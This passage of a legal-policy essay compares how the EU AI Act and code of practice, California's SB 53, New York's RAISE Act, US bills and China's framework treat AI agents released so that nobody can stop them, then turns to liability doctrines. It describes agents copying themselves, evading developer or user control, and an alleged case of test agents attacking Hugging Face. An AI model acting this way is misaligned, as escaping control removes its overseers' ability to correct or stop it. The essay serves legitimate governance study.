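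For doubtful cases, the code directs readers to the probability and severity of the harm and to the Act's definition of systemic risk. The motive of whoever started an agent could affect how likely harm is, but neither test requires a particular motive, so the code is better read as covering deliberate release. Yoshua Bengio, one of the code's chairs, also led the 2025 safety report, which counts intentional cases as loss of control. This is only weak evidence for that reading, because the code went through several rounds of comment from companies, civil society and other experts.

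### Recital 110

Recital 110 supports the opposite reading. It lists risks that international bodies had identified by 2024, starting with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This wording treats misuse as intentional and control problems as unintended. The programmer's release fits neither category, because she meant no harm and intended the control problem. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) repeats the phrase "unintended issues of control".

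A developer that wanted to leave deliberate release out of its risk assessment would rely on this recital. The code has no general category for misuse. Its mandatory risks are loss of control, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. If the programmer's release isn't loss of control, it fits none of the others, and the developer would have to deal with it only if its own wider search for risks identified it as systemic.

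The word "unintended" in recital 110 doesn't settle whether deliberate release counts as loss of control, though. The recital describes its list of risks as incomplete and as what international approaches have identified "so far". Within a year of the Act's entry into force, the 2025 safety report had described intentional loss of control. The recital also doesn't specify whose intention matters, and the model's developer presumably didn't intend the programmer to release it. The same list later includes the risk of models making copies of themselves, with no condition about intent. The code's drafters, who say they took recital 110 into account, left "unintended" out of their definition of loss of control.

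### Whether developers must plan for it

The code requires signatories to write scenarios showing how each risk might come about. The number and detail need only be "appropriate", and the code doesn't prescribe any particular scenario, including one about deliberate release. But a developer would struggle to justify leaving that scenario out, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's use, and the code's glossary says this includes use by people other than the developer.

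The code also lists sources of risk for developers to consider. One is "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors to misuse the model", which covers the man who tells an agent to disable hospital computers and then destroys the keys, but not the programmer. Her case fits better under entries that don't require bad intent, such as the level of human oversight, how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards, and the use of a model for work that doesn't suit it.

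Including the programmer's case changes what the developer has to test. Suppose a developer finds that its model never copies itself unless told to, and concludes that loss of control is unlikely. That finding might be reassuring about the trading firm's agent, but it is irrelevant to the programmer's, because she gives the instruction. For her case, the developer has to test whether the model *can* keep copies running. For each mandatory risk, signatories must set measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities. They may also take its propensities into account, but a developer that relied mainly on good behaviour would miss the risk of deliberate release.

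The code lists release and distribution strategy as a separate source of risk. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off an agent that depends on it. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the code requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Under the Act, a recall only has to aim to take an AI system out of service. None of these measures would reach the programmer's copies of an open-weight model, so the assessment before publication is the developer's last good chance to prevent a release like hers. The code suggests withholding the parameters at first, and it requires safeguards robust enough for the way the developer distributes the model.

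After publication, the developer must keep monitoring, for instance by watching public forums, software repositories and known malware. If a project like Automaton started running thousands of self-copying agents on its model, this could be a material change in the model's use. The developer would then have to update its risk report and send the updated report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it.

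### When a release becomes a serious incident

The duty to report incidents depends on harm. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

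The EU AI Act's list of reportable incidents does not include losing control of an AI. If a programmer deliberately releases an AI and destroys her keys to it, the developer does not have to report this, even if she announces it online and the developer reads the announcement.

If harm follows, the code sets a deadline for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

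| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or escape of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The entry on escaped parameters covers parameters that leave "secure storage" through the actions of the model itself or an unauthorised person. It usually won't apply to an open-weight model, because anyone is allowed to download the parameters.

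The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, so the reports could end while the agent is still running.

One could object that an agent doing what its owner told it to do involves no "incident or malfunction". Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) gives the objection some support. According to DLA Piper (2025), the draft generally treats an incident as an unplanned deviation in an AI system's performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. However, the draft concerns high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk.

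The objection would also exclude cyberattacks, because somebody plans almost every one, yet the code requires developers to report serious ones within five days. Recital 115 refers simply to a case where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". So a harmful release is probably reportable even if the releaser planned all of it.

A release that has hurt nobody might still be a "near miss", the code's term for a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, though they can be grounds for updating the risk report.

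### People and companies outside the duties

The programmer herself has few duties, if any. She may be a "provider", the Act's term for a developer, because Article 3 includes someone who builds an AI system and puts it into service for her own use under her own name. This would not apply if she acts anonymously. She might instead be a "deployer", a person who uses an AI system under her authority, but that category excludes personal, non-professional activity, which might include trading with her savings but would not include trading for clients.

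Her legal category matters little if the agent is an ordinary AI system, because the Act puts hardly any duties on those. The European Commission confirms that the Act covers AI agents but imposes no obligations on minimal-risk systems. A trading agent would probably be minimal-risk, though the Act may require that the people it deals with be told it is an AI. An agent that screened job applicants could count as high-risk, and high-risk systems need human oversight. An agent that nobody can stop could hardly meet that requirement, which doesn't apply until December 2027.

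The Act also bans some practices outright, but releasing an unstoppable agent is not one of them. The July amendments added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They prohibit putting such a system into service if this output is its purpose, or if the output is reasonably foreseeable and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. This wording could be a useful model for a ban on agents that nobody can stop, which would cover the programmer under the first condition and a careless trading firm under the second.

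Someone who modifies an open-weight model can take on the developer's duties, but rarely does. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the duties apply only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the indicative threshold as more than a third of the original training compute.

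If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for a modifier is 10^25. If the programmer used 10^21 operations to retrain the model to ignore shutdown requests, she would have used a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Such a small change could matter more for loss of control than a large one that made the model better at translation. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could argue that her change significantly increased the systemic risk, but a lone programmer is unlikely to expect that.

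The original developer remains responsible for the model it published, and under the code it should consider how easily others could remove the safeguards. But it has duties under Article 55 only if the model counts as one with systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold as having systemic risk, and it says that autonomy and access to tools can be decisive. Until it does so, the developer of a model below the threshold has no duty under the Act to assess loss of control.

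The code's chairs assumed when drafting it that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they warn in their statement that the threshold may soon cover hundreds of models. Raising the threshold would keep the rules focused on the most advanced models, but a releaser doesn't need one of those, since even the fairly small version of Qwen that Air and colleagues tested could copy itself. The Act also requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so as more small models become able to copy themselves, a developer could argue that the danger no longer qualifies, even though it is growing.

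Hosting companies are mostly outside the Act too. Its "operators" include providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but not companies that only rent out servers. Such a company could therefore keep renting servers to the programmer's agent without breaching the Act, although other laws may apply.

### What applies in December 2026

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers, including Article 55 |
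| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the developers' duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers' duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
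| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The July amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026 and August 2027. They did not change the dates for model developers, which come from the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They also did not change Article 55 or the maximum fine for model developers, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

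Since July the AI Office has also had sole authority over most AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose daily penalties. If a model developer sold a self-copying agent built on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise both the model and the agent. The programmer used someone else's model, so a national authority would supervise her agent. The amending regulation mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

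### The two agents

If the trading firm and the programmer are both in the EU, and the developer of the model they used has signed the code and has duties under Article 55, the developer should have considered both cases before publishing the model. The firm's agent fits the code's definition and recital 110, since its escape is an unintended problem of control. The programmer's agent fits the definition but not the recital's wording. The definition should decide the matter because it is closer to the Act's own test for systemic risk.

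Under the Act, the developer might have to report the escaped agent but not the released one. The escaped agent moved the firm's money into its own wallet. If it took enough to cause serious harm, the developer would have to report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The programmer gave her agent its money willingly, so there is no such harm to report.

If the agents go on to do the same damage, the deadline is the same regardless of the programmer's intention. It is five days if copies of either agent break into a company's network and steal its customers' passwords, provided the breach is serious. It is two days if they permanently disable part of a power grid.

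Neither the firm nor the programmer had to ensure that someone could stop its agent, since a trading agent of this kind probably isn't high-risk. Victims might still have a claim under other laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive. The developer may also take a long time to learn that its model was involved, because it receives no usage records from an open-weight model. The police, the press or a victim would have to identify the model, and no deadline would start until then.

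## Deliberate release under American and Chinese rules

California uses the phrase "loss of control" in a statute, whereas the EU uses it in a voluntary code. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't define the phrase.

The act requires large developers to assess *catastrophic risks* in advance. It also requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* afterwards. The programmer's release could count as one and not the other.

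Both concern "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and the fairly small version of Qwen that copied itself in tests presumably falls far below it. Someone who retrains a published model becomes a "frontier developer" only if she uses that much computing herself, so the programmer would not become one by removing a model's safeguards. For the rest of this comparison, suppose that the programmer and the trading firm both used an open-weight model above the threshold.

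### What makes a risk catastrophic

A catastrophic risk combines a level of harm with a type of conduct. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses of more than $1 billion. In that incident, the model must also do one of these things:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
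- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The risk must be foreseeable, and something the developer does with the model must contribute materially to the harm. Publishing an open-weight model can qualify, because the act's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk requires both the harm and the conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* mistakenly lists them as alternatives, which would make any evasion of control a catastrophic risk even if it threatened nobody.

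The harm threshold leaves out much of what a released trading agent might do. An agent that steals $1 million a month would need more than 83 years to pass $1 billion, and a court might not treat thousands of separate thefts as a single incident. If its copies all sold at once and caused a stock market crash, the fall in share prices wouldn't count, because the act excludes losses in the value of equity.

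### Crime without oversight

If the programmer's agent breaks into a bank's network and empties the accounts, the rule on unsupervised crime applies to it as easily as to the trading firm's agent. The act's test is whether there was meaningful human oversight, regardless of how the oversight ended or whether anyone wanted it to end.

This rule covers more than loss of control. An owner might go on holiday and leave an agent running for two weeks without looking at it. If the agent stole during that time, the thefts would take place without oversight, even though she could have stopped it at any moment.

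The case of an owner who can watch but can't intervene is more debatable. The programmer may be able to follow her agent's trades on a public blockchain, and a developer might call that oversight, but it is hardly "meaningful" if she can't stop a theft she sees.

The short list of crimes doesn't include money laundering or selling passwords that somebody else stole, although breaking into a company to steal the passwords would be a cyberattack. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was broader. It referred to "limited" human oversight and to any crime in the state's penal code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

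### Evading the developer or the user

It is less clear whether an agent "evades" control when its user told it to run free. Evading someone's control presumably means escaping control that the person has or is trying to use, and the programmer isn't trying to use any. Her agent does evade the hosts that delete its copies, but the act mentions only the developer and the user, not hosts, the police or the courts.

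The answer may change if she changes her mind. Suppose she tells the agent to stop, and it carries on because she once told it to ignore her. It is evading the control she is trying to exercise, but it is also following her earlier instructions. I see two possible readings here, and the act doesn't define "user" or settle which instruction matters.

The later instruction seems the better test, because control over an agent includes being able to change its orders. A developer could reply that an agent built to ignore its developer isn't evading her control, because she has none left.

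The word "or" matters when the developer and the user want different things. On the ordinary reading, evading either one's control is enough. If a model instead had to evade both, an agent that escaped from a hospital's computers wouldn't count as long as the developer could cut it off, even if the developer didn't know anything was wrong. The legislature seems unlikely to have wanted that.

The act may cover an agent that evades either its developer's control or its user's. In that case, it would cover the programmer's agent if she had used a model that runs only on its developer's servers, and the agent had followed her instructions to open new accounts under false names after the developer closed hers. The agent would be obeying its user but evading its developer. But she used an open-weight model, and its developer never had control over her copy, which also made the agent easy to release.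 Her agent therefore probably falls outside this part of the definition.

The trading firm's agent is covered because it evaded its user. The law firm Goodwin shortens the phrase to "evading developer control" in its summary of the act. That wording would leave out the trading firm's agent too, since the trading firm used the same open-weight model.

### What developers must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

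- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

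The act's definition of an incident has no condition about intent, so it probably covers the programmer's agent once someone is hurt. A developer could still argue that deliberate release isn't loss of control by pointing to the act's opening findings, which refer to risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. If loss of control is the example of a malfunction, an agent that works as its owner intended might not qualify. This argument is weaker than the one from the EU's recital 110, because the findings don't describe loss of control as unintended.

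Injury to one person meets the harm requirement for a loss-of-control incident under California's SB 53, but financial loss of any size does not. If the agent stole $900 million without injuring anyone, the theft would not be a loss-of-control incident, and it would also be too small to count as harm from a catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, that amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

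The word "causing" could also lead to disputes. Suppose a man tells a self-copying agent to disable hospital computers and then destroys the keys. If a patient dies in the first minute of the attack, keeping the keys would have made no difference, and the developer could argue that the man's instruction, not the loss of control, caused the death. If a patient dies on the third day, when someone with the keys could have ended the attack, the loss of control is plainly one of the causes.

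All frontier developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But the act's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

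The programmer and the hosts have no duty to report. Any member of the public may report, so a host could report copies that keep reappearing, or the programmer could report her own agent.

### Whether the developer would know

The 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, and developers have missed incidents on their own computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, notes the company's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

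About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

If OpenAI could miss hundreds of agents that were supposed to stay inside its own research environment, the developer of an open-weight model is unlikely to notice one programmer's agent on rented servers. As under the EU's rules, the developer would probably learn about it only from outsiders.

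Because of the injury condition, the attack on Hugging Face was not a reportable loss of control under SB 53 if it hurt nobody, however many agents took part. California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same definitions as California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the original's "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The arguments about unsupervised crime, evading control and the lack of a definition for loss of control therefore apply in New York too.

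The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, differs from California's law mainly in its reporting deadline. A developer has 72 hours to report after it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same in both states.

Suppose a hospital emails a developer on Monday morning with convincing records showing that a released agent running on the developer's model has injured a patient. In New York, the developer must report by Thursday morning. In California, it has at least 15 days, and might get longer by arguing that it hasn't "discovered" the incident until it has checked the records itself. The New York wording suits deliberate release better, because the first evidence will usually come from outsiders.

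New York's act applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or "operating in whole or in part" in the state. It might apply if just one copy of the programmer's agent ran on a server in Manhattan, even if she and the model's developer were both elsewhere.

### Autonomy that a user requested

Earlier bills distinguished human actions from a model's own more sharply than the current laws do. SB 1047 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of RAISE, used almost the same words.

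This phrase very clearly excludes deliberate release from loss of control. The trading firm's agent copied itself without being asked, so the copying could have been an incident, but the same copying by the programmer's agent could not be one, at least under this phrase, because she asked for it.

But what a user requested is often unclear. If the programmer tells her agent only to "make money and keep running", renting a server in Finland seems to be within her request. Selling stolen passwords probably isn't, although it makes money. Broader instructions leave fewer actions outside the request, so the rule would be least likely to apply to the people who release agents most recklessly.

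Other parts of those definitions could have covered her anyway. The original RAISE Act also listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model". A developer whose licence banned unstoppable agents might therefore have had to report hers if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The original act also limited when harm by an "intervening human actor" could count as a result of the developer's activities. Those activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the harm had to be something reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced. This clause fits a person who uses a model to attack someone, but it is harder to apply to the programmer, who had stopped acting long before her agent did any damage. The amended act drops the clause.

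Under both earlier texts, an incident could count before anyone was hurt, as long as it showed an increased risk, but this useful provision was lost when the wording changed. California and New York's current definition of loss of control probably includes deliberate release, but it applies only after a death or injury, when the agent may already have many copies.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. This would not have stopped the programmer's agent, because the requirement covered only models and copies the developer controlled.

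### Bills in Congress

The federal bills are closer to treating loss of control as an event that matters in itself, but none of them is law.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines a loss-of-control scenario mainly as an AI system deviating from what its human "designers or operators" wanted. The system might disobey its instructions, exceed its intended scope or subvert a shutdown mechanism. The programmer both designed and operated her agent, so it probably doesn't deviate while it follows her orders. However, the model's developer could also count as a designer, and presumably never intended anyone to build an agent that nobody can stop. As with SB 53, the outcome could depend on how "or" is interpreted.

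The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, borrows much of California's wording but removes the condition about injury. It lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before a House committee. If it passed, it would replace the reporting rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, and give developers 72 hours to report.

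The programmer's agent could then be reportable on Monday, before it had harmed anyone. But the bill doesn't define loss of control either. The commentary interprets the phrase to include any model that breaks out of its testing environment, and recommends a definition that would make this certain. A definition that covered only such breakouts would exclude the programmer's agent, because it didn't break out of a testing environment.

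Two narrower bills use other tests. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to report incidents such as a model attempting to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. "Human oversight" is broader than control by a developer or user, so it could include an agent's efforts to avoid hosts and the police. A House "kill switch" bill would let the Homeland Security secretary act against an AI that evades shutdown orders, or in a loss-of-control scenario, according to an article from the Office of Rep. Lieu. Neither test clearly depends on who told the AI to evade oversight or shutdown.

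The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain "precursor" traits. Because this test depends on a system's traits rather than anyone's plans for it, the result is the same whether the system escapes or is released. If the programmer's agent had one of the listed traits, it would be illegal even if she had kept her keys.

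### China's framework

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, is non-binding guidance. It warns that future AI systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and compete with humans for control.

The programmer's agent does the first two of these, and the framework makes no exception for cases where a person asked for them. Competing with humans for control sounds more like something an AI would do on its own initiative, so the drafters may have been thinking mainly of escapes. But the framework also calls for AI to remain under human control, and someone who destroys the only keys to an agent clearly goes against that, whatever her motive.

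The framework is guidance, so it has no equivalent of California's injury condition or New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. It can therefore describe loss of control broadly without specifying exactly which cases a developer must report.

### The wordings compared

The table assumes that the model is large enough for each text to apply. "Escaped" refers to the trading firm's agent and "released" to the programmer's.

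| Text | Status in December 2026 | What the wording turns on | Which agent it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, crime without oversight | Law | Outcome: serious crime and very large harm | Both, if the harm is large enough |
| SB 53, evading control | Law | What the developer or user wants, plus very large harm | Escaped; released only if it evades the developer, or perhaps if the programmer tries to stop it |
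| SB 53, loss-of-control incident | Law | Outcome: death or injury | Escaped, and probably released, once someone is hurt |
| RAISE Act as amended | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 |
| SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, "other than at the request of a user" | Vetoed; replaced | The user's intent | Escaped; released only if it goes beyond the programmer's request |
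| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | The intent of designers or operators | Escaped; probably not released, unless the model's developer counts as a designer |
| FRONTIER Act, loss-of-control incident | Bill | Outcome: loss of control, with no injury needed | Escaped, and probably released |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | The system's traits | Either, if it has a listed trait |
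| *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* | Guidance | Outcome: what the system does and whether humans keep control | Escaped, and probably released |

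## Who is liable for a released system

Whether a victim gets compensation and whether the programmer goes to prison depend mostly on rules about crime, carelessness, dangerous things and defective products, which are older and more general than the rules on reporting to regulators. Few of these older rules mention loss of control.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how weak network security was. He launched the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise where it came from.

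The worm could get into a computer in four ways. It could exploit errors in two programs, one for email and one for looking up other users. It could also guess passwords, or exploit a feature that let people with privileges on one machine use another without a password.

Morris didn't want to disrupt anyone's work. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally moved on if the computer reported one. But Morris feared that other programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He expected the extra copies to disappear when people shut their computers down, typically every week or two.

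This would have worked if the worm had queried each computer only a few times. A computer that returned "yes" seven times between shutdowns would gain one extra copy, but one that did so 7,000 times would gain a thousand. Morris had badly underestimated the number of queries, and computers crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research facilities.

When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

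The worm followed fixed rules, and people could remove it from one machine at a time once they knew how. But Morris, like the programmer, knowingly released a program that copied itself, made it hard to shut down and kept no working way to stop it.

### What the prosecutors had to prove

The law at the time punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and so causes a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that prosecutors also had to prove he intended the loss.

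The Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the law put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access, which the judges took as a sign that the damage needn't be intentional. A committee report gave Morris some support by calling the offence "malicious damage", but the judges gave more weight to the law's wording and structure.

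He also argued that he had merely exceeded his authority, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges replied that he had used a hole in the email program to enter other people's computers, not to send email, and that the worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. Another appeal court also refused to require an intent to cause damage, in a 1996 case that the law professor Orin Kerr cites.

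So a releaser who intends her agent to break into computers can be guilty even if she hopes it does no damage. But the ruling against Morris, who designed the break-ins himself, doesn't apply to the programmer, who never asked for any. If her agent breaks into a bank six months later, she hasn't intended any unauthorised access. Someone who told an agent to find computing power "by any means" would be at greater legal risk, because a jury could infer that she intended the break-ins.

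Congress has since split the offence into three. Under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors have to prove one of these combinations:

| What the person did | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|
| Knowingly caused the transmission of a program, code or command | Intended it |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Was reckless about it |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | None required, but there must be both damage and loss |

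Morris would probably fall under the second or third offence today. The programmer knowingly transmitted a program, but she didn't intend damage, and the other two offences require intentional access. The act therefore seems not to cover someone who releases an agent knowing that it might break into computers and not caring whether it does. She might be guilty of another crime, but fraud generally requires intent to defraud.

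### Carelessness

A victim can sue the programmer for negligence without proving that she meant any harm. The victim must show that the programmer owed a duty to take reasonable care, that she failed to take it, and that this failure caused the kind of harm whose risk made her conduct careless.

American courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the programmer could have paid a lawyer $500 to keep a spare key, and there was a 2% chance that the agent would do $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20,000, so destroying the only keys was careless. Nobody knows the real probability, but the spare key would be worth $500 even if the chance of harm were 0.1%.

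The victim has an easier case against the programmer because she released the system deliberately, which is an obvious mistake. If the trading firm's agent escapes, the victim has to find out what the firm should have done differently, perhaps by studying months of security records.

In the United States and England, though, negligence law usually doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses. A cyclist hit by a car because the agent disabled traffic lights could sue for her injuries, but an investor who lost his savings because the agent crashed the price of a token usually couldn't sue for his loss. A trading agent is more likely to cause financial losses than injuries.

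### Abnormally dangerous activities

People who blast rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if they were careful. This is strict liability, and an influential American summary of the law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, applies it to an activity that meets two conditions:

1. The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.
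2. The activity is not one of common usage.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI systems this way. His argument relies on the first condition, because even careful developers don't yet know how to make these systems reliably safe.

One objection to strict liability is that AI is now in very common use. Whether this applies to deliberate release depends on whether a court describes the activity as running an AI agent, which is common, or as running one that nobody can stop, which is not. It is harder to show that the release would be physically dangerous even with reasonable care. An agent that can only sell second-hand books poses little physical danger. If the danger comes from giving up the ability to recall the agent, reasonable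 care would remove most of it, since the programmer could have kept that ability. That would suggest negligence is the better fit.

Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case concerns a chatbot that OpenAI still runs, so even a complete victory for Florida would not settle how these rules apply to an agent that nobody runs.

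### Tigers, dogs and feral pigs

Someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for any injury it causes, no matter how securely it was caged. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if she knew that this particular dog was dangerous, though many places have stricter laws. Kelley and colleagues compared robots to domesticated animals in 2010. The comparison is attractive for AI agents because an animal can also do things its owner neither ordered nor expected.

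What happens after the owner releases the animal matters more here. Hu and Fangting summarise the law as holding owners liable for harm by their animals and nobody liable for harm by feral ones. They point out that this classification decides who is accountable, whatever the animal is capable of. For example, a feral pig can do the same damage to a garden as a farm pig, but there is someone to sue only if the farm pig did it.

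If courts applied this to AI, the programmer could escape liability by abandoning her agent, which would absurdly reward her for making it unstoppable. Animal law has ways to prevent this. Hu and Fangting note that many places make abandoning an animal a crime. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a person who gives up an animal also remains its keeper until somebody else becomes the keeper. Under a similar rule for agents, the programmer would be liable for hers until someone else took it over, which might never happen.

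American law has an exception that would suit the programmer better. Under the traditional rule, the keeper of a native wild animal, such as a local fox, is no longer strictly liable for it once it has escaped and returned to its natural state. Hu and Fangting describe blockchains as a kind of nature in which agents can live, so a defendant could argue that the exception covers her agent too. But unlike the fox, which was a risk to local hens before anyone caught it, the agent posed no risk until the programmer built it. It is more like a non-native animal such as a tiger, whose keeper generally remains liable after it escapes.

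The English rule could also discourage people from capturing ownerless agents to shut them down. Hu and Fangting imagine a market in which people earn bounties by capturing such agents and become their new owners. Under the rule, anyone who obtained an agent's keys to shut it down would briefly become responsible for everything it did. Such a law would need an exemption for people who take control only to stop an agent.

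### Companies with nobody in them

A releaser could also try to make a company the system's legal owner. The law professor Shawn Bayern described how in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common American business form whose owners are called members. The founder creates an LLC with herself as the only member, writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software decides, and then resigns. Bayern argued that the software would then control a company that could own property, sign contracts and appear in court, although the software itself is not a legal person.

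Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Two LLCs that own each other might avoid this, since each would have a member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejects Bayern's reading of the statutes, and a judge might well refuse to let anyone use them for this purpose.

Lynn LoPucki takes the possibility more seriously. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest would help them most. LoPucki also doubts that governments could prevent such companies. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a place with looser rules. States and countries also compete to attract registrations, which gives each a reason not to be strict.

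A company without members might still be better for a victim than no company, because it has a name, an address and assets that a court can order seized, whereas the programmer's agent has only a wallet. Limited liability wouldn't fully protect the founder either, because it shields members from the company's debts but not from claims over their own carelessness. If she was negligent in setting up the company and leaving it, the victim could still sue her.

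Qu and colleagues consider giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal identity for the same practical reason. A court could then fine an agent, order it to stop, or require it to carry insurance, without granting it human-like rights. However, they warn that full legal personhood could shield people who want an agent to take the blame. They prefer to make the agent's money seizable and to keep people liable if they materially helped to deploy it or profited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards.

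### Finding someone who can pay

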